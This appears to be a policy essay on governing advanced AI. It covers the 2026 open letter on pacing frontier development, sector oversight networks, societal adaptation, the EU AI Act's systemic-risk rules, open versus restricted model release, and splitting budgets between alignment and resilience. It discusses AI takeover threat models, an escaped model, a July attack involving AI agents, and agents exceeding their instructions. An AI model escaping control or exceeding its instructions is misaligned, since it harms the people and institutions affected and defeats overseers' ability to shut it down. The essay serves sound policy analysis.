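In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the technical and legal means to slow everyone down together. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

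They asked for the ability to slow down, without calling for anyone to do so yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praises this wording because people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger is. For the same reason, the number of signatures is a poor guide to how many signatories would support an actual slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes signatories who disagree with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

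OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said companies may have to pace AI development to allow "enough time for society to harden", according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). A Cambridge researcher might have given the same reason for slowing down. On this reasoning, a pause would delay the hazard while other people reduced society's vulnerability.

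A pause in AI development works only if the time is used to reduce vulnerabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country needs 36 months to secure its hospitals and power grid, and that a dangerous AI system is 24 months away. A 12-month pause would give the country enough time. But if the pause makes everyone less anxious and the work slows to half speed while it lasts, the country will complete only six months' worth of work during the pause and still be six months short when the system arrives.

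### Monitoring and adaptation

Controlling developers isn't enough to address accumulating damage, because no single developer causes it. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of oversight bodies that each monitor one sector, such as energy or finance, and share what they learn. She compares them to the financial regulators who look for risks to the whole banking system.

Sharing matters because a pattern may not be visible within a single sector. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten regulators each hear of two failures a year involving the same AI model. Two failures look like bad luck, so nobody investigates, but all twenty together would suggest a fault in the model. Kasirzadeh sees the same weakness in research and policy, and calls it the "risk fragmentation problem".

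She would combine this network with central control in a tiered framework. A central body would oversee the development of the most advanced AI, while the sector bodies tracked the combined effects of AI systems already in use. She also wants researchers to give as much attention to how social risks build up as to how a superintelligence might fail.

This is a sensible arrangement while nobody knows which hypothesis is closer to the truth. But she doesn't specify how much accumulated damage should trigger action, or what the sector bodies could order companies to do. The two levels would also need to cooperate closely, because if an AI agent shut down a power station, the energy regulator might record an equipment failure while the central body was searching for an escaped model.

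Monitoring finds weaknesses but doesn't repair them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, offers a way to look for repairs. It divides the path to harm into five stages: somebody develops an AI capability, it becomes available to users, somebody uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Alignment research and licensing act on the first two stages. Adaptation means acting on the other three, taking the available AI as given.

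For example, a criminal might use AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. The company could hide staff contact details to make the attack harder to attempt. It could train staff to recognise such emails and require a second person's approval before anyone opens sensitive files, so fewer attempts succeed. It could also keep some false documents on its servers to make stolen information less useful.

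The same method applies when institutions hand too many decisions to AI. Bernardi and colleagues suggest limiting automation in the most important roles until AI systems have proved trustworthy, having humans check and audit the systems' decisions, and creating powers to remove a harmful system from a critical role. They offer these as examples and don't claim to have shown that any would work.

Bernardi and colleagues argue for adaptation partly because AI is getting cheaper. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million at least, and two years later another company offered similar performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. As costs fall, a rule covering every model above a fixed level of ability could eventually apply to individuals. This problem is a weaker objection to limits on the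 most advanced systems, which few organisations can afford to build, and Bernardi and colleagues accept that such limits may remain more practical.

Ordinary resilience measures also fit this view. Hospitals can keep backup power, and cities can practise restarting the grid. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so a bank that wants diverse suppliers may need a person or a conventional program as its backup.

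Some public money is available for such work. In October 2024 Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, began offering grants of up to £200,000 per project for research on "systemic AI safety". The programme covers protecting society and infrastructure as well as individual models. Grants of that size can pay for a study of how hospitals would cope without AI, but are unlikely to cover the backup equipment.

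### What the EU means by systemic risk

The EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", which sounds like the Cambridge researchers' main concern, only for risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" (models that can perform many kinds of task). The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can designate other models, and may consider how many businesses use them.

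These rules mostly address the hazard, because they depend on what a model can do and place duties on its developer. If every bank in Europe replaced its loan officers with the same modestly capable model, the banks could become very vulnerable to a shared mistake, but the model would fall outside the category unless the Commission designated it.

The explanatory text in *Recital 110* of the EU AI Act is broader. It mentions disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes, and notes that systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category. Regulators could use that flexibility to cover slower social harms, but companies would find it harder to know what the law required of them.

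A voluntary code of practice helps developers comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires developers to assess four risks in every case:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation

Developers must also look for other risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes as examples. Of the five kinds of harm in Kasirzadeh's MISTER scenario, only manipulation and insecurity clearly match the four required risks. Surveillance, economic destabilisation and violations of rights receive attention only if a developer identifies them as additional risks.

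The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to model providers, not to the AI systems other companies build with their models. Each developer assesses its own model, so the process could miss small effects that are dangerous only in combination. Other EU laws cover part of the gap. Since January 2025, for example, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to test how well they would withstand computer failures and to plan for leaving critical suppliers.

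### Resilience without fear of takeover

Someone can favour resilience without accepting either of Kasirzadeh's hypotheses. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work even when the technology improves quickly.

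People who see advanced AI as a vulnerability amplifier doubt that an AI takeover would get far. They argue that a company won't put an AI system in charge of anything important until it has performed well in less important work, and that a system that pursued paperclips regardless of the harm would fail long before then. They worry more about inequality, concentrated power and the loss of social trust.

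Narayanan and Kapoor also think defences often work better outside the model. A model asked to write a marketing email can't detect whether the user plans to use it for fraud, but an email provider can scan messages for suspicious links. They recommend resilience as the general approach to catastrophic risks and argue that restricting AI to a few companies would create single points of failure.

The account of slow adoption fits British finance, where few firms have given AI agents broad autonomy. It fits AI companies less well, since Anthropic is already handing a growing share of its research to AI. Slow adoption by banks and ministries would offer little protection against a misaligned system at the company that built it.

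The attack on Hugging Face also weakens the argument that AI systems must earn access to power by performing well in less important work, because nobody had promoted those agents to a position of trust. The agents were still a long way from controlling anything essential, so the attack doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about takeover.

### Whether to restrict or release powerful models

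The two views can conflict over who should have the most capable models. Suppose a government allows only three companies to build and run them. Inspectors can watch three companies closely, and criminals will find dangerous models harder to obtain. But hospitals, banks and government departments will all depend on the same three suppliers, so one failure could disrupt many of them at once. The owners will also gain the kind of concentrated power that Davidson fears.

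Open release has roughly the opposite effects. The developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone with suitable computers can run the model. A hospital with its own copy can keep working when the supplier fails, and outside researchers can examine it. Hugging Face relied on an open model to investigate the July attack.

However, a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied, and small teams can cheaply remove its safeguards. Bernardi and colleagues point out that people have already used open models to make images of child abuse and fake sexual images of real people. If an open model turned out to be dangerously misaligned, nobody could find and shut down every copy.

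Restricting access to a model can also fail. Meta made its Llama model available to selected researchers, and within a week somebody had leaked it online. Governments that rely entirely on keeping a model secret will be badly prepared if it leaks.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* reports that the July attack led some industry leaders to argue for open models while others opposed them. Whether a model should be open probably depends on what it can do. An open model that summarises documents could benefit most companies and would help few criminals do anything new. A model that could guide a beginner through making a deadly pathogen would be far too dangerous to publish, however much competition it created.

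Staged release, in which defenders get a capable model before the public does, is a possible compromise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that power companies need six months to fix the flaws a restricted model finds. If open models take nine months to match it, the companies finish three months early. If open models catch up in four months, attackers have two months to exploit whatever the companies haven't yet fixed. Staged release therefore needs a deadline for repairs as well as a list of trusted users.

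### Whether simple fixes excuse neglect

Liu and colleagues warn that an easy technical solution can create a moral hazard, where people take less care because they feel protected. A government unwilling to make difficult reforms might fund AI safety research and announce that it had dealt with the danger. Its citizens would have only "symbolic" safety if society had meanwhile become more fragile.

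OpenAI made a mistake of this kind when it resumed testing in July after fixing a single flaw. But the signatories of the open letter, who include some of the leading technical experts in AI, asked for governance tools as well as technical ones. Licensing and international monitoring also need competent institutions. The criticism is fair when someone relies on alignment research alone, but it doesn't cover everything that people who fear a takeover propose.

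Resilience could also become an excuse. A company might argue that because hospitals now have good emergency plans, it can safely release a model it doesn't fully control. Governments may be able to pursue both kinds of measure, as they do with climate change when they pay for sea walls and try to cut emissions. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 27% of the money spent on climate change goes to adaptation.

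Liu and colleagues acknowledge that attempts to reduce vulnerability can cause new problems. Kasirzadeh's network could do this if all its members analysed their data with the same AI model. They would share the model's blind spots, and a fault in the model could leave every sector unmonitored at once.

### Whether resilience diverts effort from a nearer danger

People who think a takeover is only a few years away may make the opposite complaint, that work on resilience takes money and attention needed for alignment. Whether they are right depends partly on how much money and attention each already receives.

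Suppose each doubling of the alignment budget reduces existential risk by 1 percentage point, and each doubling of the resilience budget by 0.3 points. All the figures are invented. The table shows the effect of moving £100 million from alignment to resilience.

| Starting budgets | Added risk from less alignment work | Risk removed by more resilience work | Net change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
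| £800 million alignment, £100 million resilience | 0.19 points | 0.30 points | −0.11 points |
| £450 million each | 0.36 points | 0.09 points | +0.27 points |

Someone who considers alignment work more than three times as effective per doubling should still move the money with the first pair of budgets, but not with the second. The best division of the £900 million would give resilience about 23%, or £208 million. Real returns are unknown, but the example shows that believing takeover is the larger danger doesn't determine where the next pound should go.

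The two kinds of work also compete less for people and money than for politicians' attention. An engineer who installs backup controls in a water plant probably wouldn't otherwise have become an alignment researcher, and a bank pays for its own emergency exercises. But a parliament that spends a year on a law about job losses may have no time that year for one about dangerous training runs.

How much a reform helps also depends on whether it takes effect before a takeover becomes possible. If a takeover might be possible within three years, a twenty-year programme to restore public trust would do little to prevent it, but better password security could help within months. If AI advances very quickly, the complaint is therefore reasonable against slow reforms, but much weaker against measures that would also make a takeover harder soon. People who expect slower progress have more reason to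 begin long reforms now, because they would have time to work.

### Measures that both views support

Some measures, such as incident reporting, are worth taking even if people continue to disagree about takeover. A record of AI agents exceeding their instructions would help alignment researchers look for signs of misalignment and help regulators see whether failures were becoming more common. Bernardi and colleagues recommend legal protection for whistleblowers as well as reporting rules. Such protection could matter when managers don't act on what their staff have noticed.

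Both views also support independent testing. A developer has commercial reasons to accept a favourable result, and outside testers are less likely to share its assumptions. Outside testers could test the organisations that use a model as well as the model itself, for instance by checking whether a hospital can keep treating patients after losing its AI system.

Better computer security makes an AI takeover harder and protects hospitals from ordinary attacks, so it would be worth investing in even if no AI system ever attempted a takeover.

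Tools for slowing AI development could also help under either view, provided governments don't use them to protect a few favoured companies. Slower development would give alignment researchers time to understand new systems and institutions time to repair the damage from earlier ones.

People who fear an AI takeover have as much reason to want manual fallback as those who hold the Cambridge view. Many plans for preventing a takeover assume that someone can turn off a dangerous AI system. If a power company's staff can run the grid by hand, they can switch off a system as soon as they distrust it. If they can't, switching it off means a blackout, so they will be tempted to leave it running while they look for more evidence. That reluctance could keep a hostile system running even if its off switch worked.
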